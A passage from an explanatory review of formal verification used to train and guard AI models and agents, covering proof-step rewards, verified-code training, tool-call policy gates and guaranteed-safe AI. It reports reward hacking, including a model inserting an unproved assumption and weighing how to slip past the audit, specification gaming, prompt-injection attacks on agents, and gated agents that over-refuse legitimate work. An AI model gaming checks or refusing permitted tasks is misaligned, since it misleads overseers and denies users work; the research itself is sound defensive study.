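Step checks can also help with reasoning in ordinary language. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), Zhang, Mao and colleagues introduce PROOF-R1, a training method for logic puzzles. The model writes each reasoning step in a fixed format that lists the statements the step relies on, its conclusion, and the logical rule that connects them.

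A solver then looks for a situation in which those statements are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose that all managers and all engineers have access to a building, and that Alex is an engineer but not a manager. The model considers only the rule about managers and concludes that Alex lacks access. The solver finds a situation where every manager has access, Alex is not a manager, and Alex has access anyway, so the step fails. If the model instead uses the rule about engineers to conclude that Alex has access, no counterexample exists and the step passes.

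Each step earns its own reward:

| Result of the check | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| The conclusion does not follow | 0.1 |
| The conclusion follows, but the step misapplies its rule or makes no progress | 0.3 |
| The step passes every check | 1 |

The check also allows each proof step to rely only on the original premises and on conclusions that have already passed, so a false conclusion can't support later ones.

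After the model answers, the software traces the proof backwards from the answer to find the steps that support it. Only these steps share the reward or penalty for the final answer. If a model reaches the right answer in four useful steps and adds three irrelevant ones, the irrelevant steps get no reward for the answer.

The experiments tested both parts of the method on the hard questions in ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles. The last two columns show the share of reasoning steps that passed the solver and the share that also applied their stated rule correctly.

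| Model and training | Correct answers | Steps that follow | Steps that also apply their rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no step checks | 37.9% | 40.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no tracing | 41.4% | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full method | 44.9% | 58.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, no step checks | 90.3% | 82.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, no tracing | 89.6% | 93.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, full method | 92.6% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

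Rewarding steps greatly improved the quality of the reasoning, even where it hardly changed the answers. Without step checks, Qwen3-8B got 90% of the answers right, but little more than half of its steps passed every check. Two training-free methods were slightly more accurate than PROOF-R1 with this model on the full set of questions, but needed many more model calls per question.

PROOF-R1 also improved results on two other sets of puzzles. On one of them, ProofWriter, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 94.9%. All these puzzles come with their premises already written in formal logic, so the experiments did not test the hard task of translating a question into logic.

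### Learning to use a solver

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the models themselves to translate problems into logic programs. The model writes a program, runs it through the solver Z3 and reads the result. It can revise the program and run it again several times before it answers.

A solver can return a valid result for a bad translation. If the model writes premises that contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, including false ones. A convincing proof must therefore show both that the premises can all be true together and that they cannot all be true if the conclusion is false.

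Sequent-Prover uses the checker to select training examples instead of giving a reward. A teacher model first attempts each problem several times without seeing the answer. The software then sorts the attempts into three groups:

- Gold attempts reach the right answer and back it with a solver run that is not trivial and uses the content of the problem.
- Silver attempts reach the right answer with weak support from the solver.
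- Rejected attempts give a wrong answer or fail in some other way, for instance because the program does not run.

The student model learns to imitate the gold attempts, including their queries and corrections. A second stage raises the probability of gold attempts relative to silver and rejected ones.

Ganguly and colleagues tested the models on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts per problem. Training raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of problems the model solved on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%, and the average number of solver calls fell from 4.1 to 2.5. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, was already at 99.1% and rose to 99.5%.

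Further tests on five hard benchmarks suggest that imitating the work with the solver greatly improved accuracy, while the stricter selection made very little difference. A model that imitated the complete gold attempts solved 40.9% of problems on all four tries, compared with 12.6% for one that imitated only the final answers. The figure fell only to 40.3% when the selection no longer required the logic to be non-trivial and to use the problem's content.

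### Checking a finished program

For programs, the check can cover every possible input. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, requires a specification of what the program must guarantee, an implementation (the code that runs), and proof annotations that help the verifier prove the implementation meets the specification.

Take a program that looks for a number x in a list and returns its position i, or the length of the list if x isn't there. Its specification has three postconditions, which must hold when the program ends:

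1. i lies between 0 and the length of the list.
2. If i is less than the length, the item at position i is x.
3. No item before position i is x.

The implementation loops through the list. The verifier can't run the loop for every possible list, so it needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. Here the invariant is that none of the items checked so far is x. The verifier derives proof obligations from all this and passes them to a solver.

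In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models on two tasks of this kind. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program without its annotations and must supply them. In code generation, it receives only the specification and must write both the code and the proof.

The model works with a live verifier for up to 20 turns. On each turn it does one of the following:

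- run the verifier and read which obligations failed, and where
- run the program on an input of its choice
- run an audit that looks for cheating
- submit the program and receive a score
- in code generation, ask a second model for help with the proof

The model may submit several times in an episode, and its best submission counts. The environment calculates the score from its own record of the verifier's results, so claiming success doesn't raise the score. Repeating a submission or wasting a turn carries a penalty of 0.25.

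### Why pass or fail gives little to learn from

The training algorithm compares several episodes of the same task. Each episode's advantage is

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where r is the episode's own reward. Training raises the probability of what the model did in episodes with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

If the reward is 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise, the model learns nothing from a group in which every episode fails, because each reward equals the group average. A model that succeeds in 1% of episodes will fail all eight in a group about 92% of the time. Tan used a variant of the algorithm that discards such groups. This keeps useless data out of the update, but the model still learns nothing about the tasks it always fails.

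A verifier's error report contains more information than pass or fail. It distinguishes an attempt that is one obligation short of a proof from a much worse one that does not compile.

### The obligation ratio

Ma, Zhang and colleagues therefore reward partial proofs. They sort the obligations into five categories and calculate

Ω = Σ w_c · r_c / Σ w_c

Here r_c is the share of obligations in category c that the program meets, and w_c is the weight of that category. The sums include only the categories that occur in the task. For code generation the weights are:

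| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Postconditions | 1 |
| Preconditions (what must hold when one part of a program calls another) | 0.5 |
| Safety (such as never reading past the end of a list) | 0.5 |
| Loop invariants | 0.25 |
| Termination | 0.25 |

Suppose the search task has its three postconditions and two safety obligations. A lazy program that always returns the length of the list meets the first two postconditions and fails the third whenever x is in the list. It never reads the list, so both safety obligations hold. Its obligation ratio is

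Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.78

That is a high ratio for a useless program. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2 added to its ratio of 1, for a total of 3, so that nearly finished work always scores well below finished work.

Comparing attempts within a group also helps. If four attempts score 0, 0.33, 0.56 and 0.78, the average is 0.42, so training favours the last two. If one attempt scores 3 and the others score 0, 0.33 and 0.78, the average is 1.03, so training discourages the other three, including the lazy program. Partial credit therefore guides the model only until it starts to find complete proofs.

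The software counts the obligations before the episode begins so that the model cannot raise its score by adding easy ones, such as an invariant that is always true. A program that does not compile gets a ratio of 0, because the verifier reports no failed obligations for it and the ratio would otherwise be 1.

The unequal weights prevent a similar problem. With equal weights, a program with meaningless invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition in a simple case.

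Annotation repair puts the highest weight on invariants and adds hidden tests, which check whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove annotations taken from a reference proof. The software inserts each reference annotation as a separate statement to prove. Adding it to the loop as another invariant would spoil the test, because the verifier may assume all of a loop's invariants while checking that each one still holds after the next pass, so the hidden invariant would help to prove itself. Programs with meaningless annotations passed most of the hidden tests when the reference annotations were added as invariants, and about a third as many when they were separate statements.

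### The integrity audit

A verifier proves only the statement it receives, so a model can cheat by changing the statement, for instance by weakening a postcondition, or by telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. The audit has a separate check for each kind of cheating.

The specification check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. The model may change the specification's layout, but it may not add, drop, weaken or strengthen any clause. The proof check searches for instructions that make the verifier accept an obligation without proof, ignoring any that came with the task.

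The complete score is

s = Ω + 2 (if the program verifies honestly) − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the proof check failed)

| What the model did | Score |
|---|---|
| Proved the whole program | 2 to 3 |
| Submitted an honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified the program by changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Submitted nothing | −1.5 |
| Told the verifier to assume what it should prove | −2 or lower |

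The penalty for submitting nothing is necessary because most early attempts score close to zero. Without the penalty, the model submitted less and less often during the first 20 training steps.

In one episode, no program could satisfy the specification. The model inferred this and inserted an unproved assumption, after which the verifier reported that every obligation held. The submission would have earned the full bonus, but the audit gave it a penalty instead. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit. Because the best submission determines the episode's score, the penalty affects that score only if no later submission does better.

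The specification check can be exact, since the correct specification is known. The proof check detects only constructs on a list of forbidden ones. During training of the largest model, audit failures fell to near zero on one benchmark and to 0.4% of code-generation submissions on the other. The model had evidently stopped using the listed forms of cheating, but the failure count can't show whether it used others.

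### What the graded reward achieved

One of the two benchmarks was DafnyBench, a collection of human-written programs. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) presents the other, built from 500 real problems in well-known Python projects. Each task includes a specification for Nagini, a Python verifier.

The main experiments used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. On DafnyBench tasks it had not trained on, the share of programs it could write and prove was 66.1% before training and 93.5% afterwards. On unseen SWE-Proof tasks, that share started at 56.3% and reached 100%. Its success rate at repairing annotations on SWE-Proof rose from 3.1% to 68.8%.

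Ma, Zhang and colleagues also trained the same model with other signals on DafnyBench:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward for pass or fail | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The graded reward worked far better than a pass-or-fail reward for code generation, but it made little difference for annotation repair, where pass-or-fail also worked well. Training the model to imitate finished proofs made it worse, probably because finished proofs contain no failed attempts and so no examples of how to repair one. The successful imitation training in Sequent-Prover used complete attempts, including errors and corrections.

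The figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from any saved version of the model on the test tasks. This applies to every trained model in the table, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. Smaller models improved much less at code generation, gaining 8 to 13 points.

Some of the success came from the second model, a proof specialist that Ma, Zhang and colleagues first trained on annotation repair and then froze. During code generation, the specialist rewrites the annotations of every submission, and the episode's score is the higher of the scores for the original and rewritten versions. Without the specialist, the trained model reached 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof.

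The training also improved code generation with Verus, a verifier for the language Rust that the model had not trained with, raising the success rate from 17.2% to 36.6%. The trained model was still weaker at proofs than a leading general model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It completed 76.7% of the DafnyBench annotation tasks, while Opus 4.7 completed 95.4% under the same conditions.

Verification added little to the training time because the verifier runs while the model is generating other attempts. Calculating the rewards took less time than either generating the text or updating the model. REVEL, by contrast, spent most of its training time building shields.

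### Satisfying the checker without doing the task

Training rewards any program that satisfies the formal specification, even if the specification's author intended something else. If a trivial program also satisfies the specification, the model will probably find it before the intended one, because the trivial program is much easier to come across by chance. Researchers call this specification gaming or specification hacking.

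Tan trained a model with seven billion parameters on 618 programming tasks that earlier researchers had translated into Dafny. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The average reward on 265 other tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

Tan then read some of the programs, which were short and became more alike during training. One task was about packing cowbells into boxes, but its specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model's program returned 0. In another, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the program just called that function. Similarly, the model learned to earn the reward of 0.1 by producing standard code that compiled but proved nothing.

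The reward already included a test for changed specifications and for assumptions that bypass the proof. The cowbell program and the function call both passed it because they left the specification unchanged and had valid proofs. The audit by Ma, Zhang and colleagues would accept them for the same reason. A fixed specification and an audit prevent the model from changing the specification, but they don't help if the specification was bad to begin with.

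It is unclear how much of the 0.581 came from such programs, since Tan examined the outputs for only five tasks. To improve the data, Tan had a language model rate a larger collection of tasks for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed. On these, training with several rounds of verifier feedback raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the first experiment, but the 31.1% is better evidence of programming ability than the 0.581.

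Fixed specifications are especially important in training. If the model also wrote the specification, it could earn the full reward by promising almost nothing.

### When the specification misses the intent

A valid proof shows that a program meets its specification. No verifier can check whether the specification matches what people wanted, because their intent exists only in their heads or in ordinary language.

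In one SWE-Proof task, a plotting program cuts off parts of a histogram. The specification requires the program to find the tight bounding box of all the points in the plot, meaning that every point lies inside the box and every side of the box touches a point. If the specification omitted the second condition, a program could pass by returning an enormous box, which would shrink the histogram to a dot.

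Ma, Mikek and colleagues test their specifications in several ways. The original faulty program must fail verification, and so must most of the versions that software creates by changing a single operator in the correct program. Other language models try to write wrong programs that pass verification, and to work out the solution from the specification alone. The cowbell specification would probably fail such tests, because almost any altered program still returns a non-negative number.

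They also measured how well a model can write specifications itself. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 problems in several forms, with three different verifiers:

| What the model received | Problems solved, according to the projects' tests |
|---|---|
| The problem description | 85.0% |
| The description and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| A correct specification and a verifier | 94.0% to 96.2% |

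A correct specification helped a lot, partly because it revealed which functions needed changing, but having the model write its own did not help. When three language models audited specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 had written, only 56% passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering too little of the required behaviour. The specifications were mostly right about the functions they described but omitted others that also had to change. An audit by language models can be wrong, but specifications failed this one more often on problems the model did not solve (92%) than on those it solved (about 51%).

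Tests also have gaps. When auditors searched for inputs on which the model's solution and the correct one behaved differently, the share of problems solved from the description alone fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. A proof is therefore considerably stronger evidence than passing tests when the specification is good, but it may be weaker evidence when the specification is poor.

The proof may also cover a different program from the one people use. In SWE-Proof, the verifier checks a simplified version of the repaired code, and the proof assumes that functions outside the repair behave as described. Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained their model to write both the simplified version and the actual repair. After training, the model wrote a fully verified program for 88.1% of the test problems, but its repair passed the project's tests on only 72.5%.

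## Checking the actions of general-purpose AI agents

General-purpose AI agents are language models that act through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, such as "cancel reservation 123", that ordinary software carries out by sending a message, changing a record or running a program. Each request consists of a tool's name and a list of arguments, so another program can inspect it before the software carries it out.

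Without a formal check, there may be no sign that an agent's tool call broke the rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied agents at a simulated airline whose software will cancel any existing reservation, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of a small model's failures, the database ended up in the wrong state and no tool reported an error.

### One call from denial to repair

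Take the rule "authenticate the customer before reading the account". In temporal logic, it is

G(read account c → O authenticate customer c)

G again means "at every step", and O means "at some earlier step". The letter c means that both events must involve the same customer. Without it, an agent that had authenticated one customer could read any customer's accounts.

The rule refers only to the past, so the checker needs a reliable record of earlier calls but does not have to predict what will happen next. This makes the rule much easier to check than a car's stopping distance.

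Suppose the shop also requires refunds to go to the original payment method. An authenticated customer wants to return a lamp she bought with a credit card. The agent requests a refund to a gift card, perhaps because someone hid an instruction to do so in text the agent read.

1. **Denial.** The checker compares the request with the shop's record of the order and blocks it. No money moves.
2. **Feedback.** The agent receives the name of the broken rule and a hint, such as "refund the original card". It can then submit a corrected call, which the checker examines like any other.
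3. **Repair.** Alternatively, software can search for a small change that makes the call acceptable. Here it replaces the gift card with the credit card and proves that the policy allows the new call.

Repair resembles projection, but there is no natural way to measure the distance between two tool calls, so the designer has to specify which edits preserve the customer's intent. For example, changing the card might preserve it, but changing the order number would not.

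### LeanGuard

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) implements these steps with policies written in Lean, the proof assistant from the previous section. A call passes if at least one of the policy's permits covers it, it meets every requirement, no prohibition applies, and the check runs without an error. Missing information therefore blocks a call. The gates that Reddy and colleagues tested instead let a call through if the gate crashes, which avoids needless blocks but gives up soundness.

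Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's decisions match the mathematical meaning of the policy for every possible history. Lean checks this proof once, when the designer builds the policy, so no call needs its own proof. The guarantee holds only if every call that matters goes through the checker and the checker's facts are correct. The checker takes its facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events, so a planted note claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect.

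The evaluation of LeanGuard used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. The policies' 45 rules took 583 lines of Lean. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks once in every setting.

| | No check | Check with bare denial | Check with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed a record | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
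| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

The forbidden calls occurred in only 28 of the 1,390 unchecked episodes, or 2%. Preventing them reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly. The drop could be due to chance when agents received feedback, but probably not when they received a bare denial. Feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated the same mistake less often.

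The repair search ran only after the episodes had ended, so the agents never received its results. Of 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, it repaired 88, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the repair changed the refund's destination to the original payment method, as in the lamp example. Most of the other denied actions required something that no edit can supply, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval.

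A second test used DTap, a collection of attacks on agents. LeanGuard lowered the success rate of malicious instructions given directly to the agent from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the policy let them read records but not change them. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75% while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The overall figures are therefore weak evidence of how LeanGuard would perform with a policy that permits ordinary work.

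A check on tool calls also can't prevent harm caused by what the agent says. Such attacks still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with the check, compared with 41.0% without it.

Blocking calls can even improve task success. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised a small model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, because wrongly cancelling a reservation would have ruined the task. Nearly all the gain came from one gate, which was right all 161 times it blocked a cancellation. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, so developers should audit each rule separately.

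### Soteria

By the time a check blocks an agent's action, an earlier call may have made the task impossible to finish. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that blocking individual unsafe actions does not guarantee that the agent will complete its task safely.

*Soteria*, by He, Desai and colleagues (2026), has the agent write a plan before it makes any tool calls. The plan is a kind of flowchart, in which each step is a tool call and later steps can depend on earlier results. The verifier Dafny checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

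Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The agent plans to look up the booking and cancel it if it is less than 24 hours old. The policy also requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. Dafny rejects the plan because one path through it skips this step, and the agent revises the plan. If no version passes within eight retries, the agent uses the best partly verified plan.

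During execution, a monitor still checks every call, because the agent may depart from its plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look at the remaining steps to see what to do instead.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The table shows results for two of them. Toolathlon is a set of long tasks, and the ones used here mostly involve working with files and documents.

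| Model and tasks | Violations without Soteria | Completed without Soteria | Completed without Soteria or any violation | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 11 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 17 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 34 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 29 | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
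| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 25 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 42 | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

There were no violations with Soteria. This was expected, since the experiment counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces, and He and colleagues corrected some of the formulas while auditing the results. The gains in completed tasks are more informative. They are large for airline and retail tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with Soteria than without it. These figures only partly support the conclusion by He and colleagues that safety and usefulness need not conflict.

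Planning alone accounts for some of the improvement. GPT-5.4-mini completed 34% of the airline tasks without a violation when it had no guard, and 44% when it wrote an unverified plan. Verification and reusable sub-plans raised this to 50%, but 12 violations remained. Adding the monitor eliminated them and raised success to 60%. Soteria raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because planning avoided wasted steps.

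### MENTOR

*MENTOR*, by Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), works out which tool calls would help the agent finish its task. It solves a game like the one between the drone and the wind, in which the agent picks a tool and the environment picks the result. The solution shows which calls are unsafe, because they break a rule now or make a later violation unavoidable, and which make progress towards something the agent still has to do.

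In one example, a company's travel manual requires employees to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seat is left. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The agent tries to book a train without checking the distance. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance. The distance is 700 km, so a flight is allowed. When the agent requests business class, MENTOR blocks that too and suggests economy. MENTOR also prevents the agent from stopping before it has made the required booking.

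Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as passed only if the agent succeeded and followed the manual every time. On simulated banking tasks, the small model Llama 3.1 passed none without MENTOR and 76% with it. The pass rate of a stronger model, Qwen3.6, rose from 82% to 90%. On a set of airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's pass rate rose from 34% to 61%.

Some small models ignored the advice. For these models, MENTOR can mask the tokens of unsafe tool names and raise the probability of useful ones. On four sets of tasks, this raised Llama 3.1's results from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. The mask treats each argument separately, so the model can still write a forbidden combination of arguments. MENTOR therefore has to check the finished call as well.

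In MENTOR, language models translate the manual into logical rules and test the translation on examples. Another model converts free-text results into facts. Errors in either step can make the checker enforce the wrong rule.

### Agents trained on a gate's verdicts

LeanGuard, Soteria and MENTOR check the actions of trained models at run time, as do most systems of this kind. A denial can change what the agent does next in the same conversation, but it does not update the model's weights. There is less work on using the checker in training.

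*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Min-Young Yu, 2026) used a gate's verdicts as training labels. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen agent first attempted tasks with the gate off, in an environment containing planted malicious instructions. Yu then replayed 2,351 episodes through the gate. Successful episodes with no forbidden call served as good examples, while bad examples ended right after a call the gate would have denied. Training raised the probability of the good examples relative to the bad ones.

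| Training | Episodes with a forbidden call | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Imitating good examples | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Also using failures without a forbidden call as bad examples | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Also using episodes with a forbidden call as bad examples | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The agents in the last two rows both learned from bad examples, but only the one whose bad examples came from the gate's denials became much more compliant. When the gate was on after training, it intervened in 8.8% of episodes instead of 39.2%.

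Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding actions. On travel tasks, the trained agent stopped creating calendar events, including legitimate ones, and its completion rate fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. In a separate airline experiment, a similarly trained agent changed no records in 60 conversations.

Errors in the gate also affect what the agent learns. The gate would have denied a call in 71 successful episodes, and in 26 of them the user had asked for that call. Yu recommends looking for such refusals before training.

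Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use the same temporal rules as a gate and as a reward, though in separate experiments. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

They trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters on a reward that combined this score with the correctness of the answer and similarity to a reference solution. Its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and its average score from 0.56 to 0.78. The tools only did arithmetic, so it is unclear how well this method would work with real software.

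Using the rules as a gate helped when a blocked agent could continue. Blocking a call once with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations was worse for four models than either blocking once or having no gate.

*RLVP*, by Li and Shi (2026), penalises the tokens that made up a forbidden action and rewards the agent for meeting requirements, such as completing a prerequisite step. It phases out these penalties and rewards once compliance stops improving. *SiLR* (2026) combines an admission check on tool calls with a reward for the agent's process. Training an agent while a live gate blocks its calls is still largely unexplored, and Yu names it as an open question.

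### What carries over from control tasks

The induction argument also applies to general-purpose agents because it holds for any policy, but it requires an acceptable action to be available at every step. For a customer-service agent, ending the conversation can often serve the same purpose as full braking. But Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping halfway through a transaction can itself cause harm.

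Action aliasing should be less of a problem, because a denied agent learns that its call failed, and feedback also gives it the reason. Without feedback, however, the agent still gets the same denial for a nearly correct call as for a hopeless one.

The advice to record the proposed action with a penalty probably applies here too, but this needs testing. The model did not write the repaired calls, so training on them on-policy could cause the same problems as training on executed actions did in the control benchmark.

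A gate is less certain to speed up learning. In the grid worlds of Pranger and Könighofer, the agent had a short list of actions, and the shield could mask every risky one. A tool call's arguments can contain any text, so the software cannot check every possible call in advance. The theorem about ideal filters also helps little here, because a policy compiled from a company manual will reject some harmless calls.

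Some control agents failed when developers removed their checker. Yu's agent did not show this dependence. In one training run, 9.2% of its episodes contained a forbidden call with the gate off, and the gate intervened in 8.8% of episodes when it was on. But this agent had collected its experience with the gate off, so a model trained with the gate on might behave differently.

### Guaranteed safe AI

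*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), proposes to demand much broader guarantees from advanced AI. Such a system would need three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

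The earlier heating example has simple versions of all three: a model of how the room cools, a minimum temperature, and a calculation of when to start heating. The proposal is to use the same approach for systems that may be far more capable than the people overseeing them. People would not have to trust the AI that produced a plan if they could check a proof that the plan is safe.

The guarantee has to be quantitative, but it may be a probability instead of a certainty. It may also rest on several world models, which matters when nobody is sure which one is right. Suppose experts are 99% confident in a set of models under which a plan has at most a 0.1% risk of disaster, and know nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case the total risk is

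0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.1%

Nearly all of this comes from doubt about the models. A better proof about the plan would hardly reduce it.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, supports this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, led the programme for almost three years before handing over to Nora Ammann, as ARIA (2026) reported in April.

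ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally planned a mathematical toolkit for modelling and verification, along with specialised AI systems that would use it. In November 2025 it dropped the specialised systems. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explains that general frontier models had improved so quickly that a broader and more powerful toolkit would be a better investment.

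The Safeguarded AI programme now aims to turn the toolkit into open infrastructure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications. Ammann's updated programme thesis has replaced the original. ARIA also has an open call for proposals, which it reviews quarterly, and expects to fund a small number of them.

### Objections and replies

Nobody has an adequate mathematical model of people and society. Engineers can bound how hard a car brakes, but they have no comparable bound on how voters will react to a message or how a market will respond to a new product. A formal check could assume the worst possible behavior from people, as it would from wind. This would be sound but would rule out almost every action.

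Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model only has to cover the effects that matter for the specification, and that it can deliberately include more possibilities than will occur. This reply works well for narrow tasks. Proving that a program never reads past the end of a list doesn't require a model of society, which may be one reason software and chips are attractive places to start. The reply is much weaker for a general assistant that advises millions of people, because nearly everything about its users could matter.

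AI might help build better models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents can learn models that formal tools can analyse. But a learned model that usually predicts well can still be wrong in the cases that matter. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) stresses that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in a world model can spread into an agent's decisions.

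Many harms are also hard to state formally. A rule can forbid a refund to the wrong card, but manipulation, unfair treatment and the gradual loss of human control are much harder to define. LeanGuard's tests show this problem on a small scale, since its rules covered tool calls and missed harmful advice. Specification gaming, described in the previous section, makes the problem harder.

One reply is to specify something narrower than "no harm", such as limits on which machines an AI may control, how much money it may spend or which substances it may order. These limits can prevent some serious accidents without requiring a definition of every harm. The framework also allows several specifications, so a plan could be required to satisfy competing definitions of harm. This makes an oversight in one definition less dangerous, but it does not help with a harm that all of them omit.

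The remaining objection is the amount of work involved. He and colleagues needed only a few hours to formalise each set of tasks into 24 to 41 formulas, but these covered the policies of small simulated businesses. A model of a national power grid or a hospital would take far more work, and people would have to keep it up to date. A company that skips this work can release its product sooner.

Proponents can point out that AI is reducing the human effort the mathematics requires. Language models already write proofs and draft specifications, and an open toolkit would let many users share the same tools instead of each building their own. But people still have to decide whether the specification means what they intended, and Dantas and colleagues identify writing correct specifications as the main bottleneck. If models draft ever longer specifications, reviewing them could become the step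 that takes the most effort.
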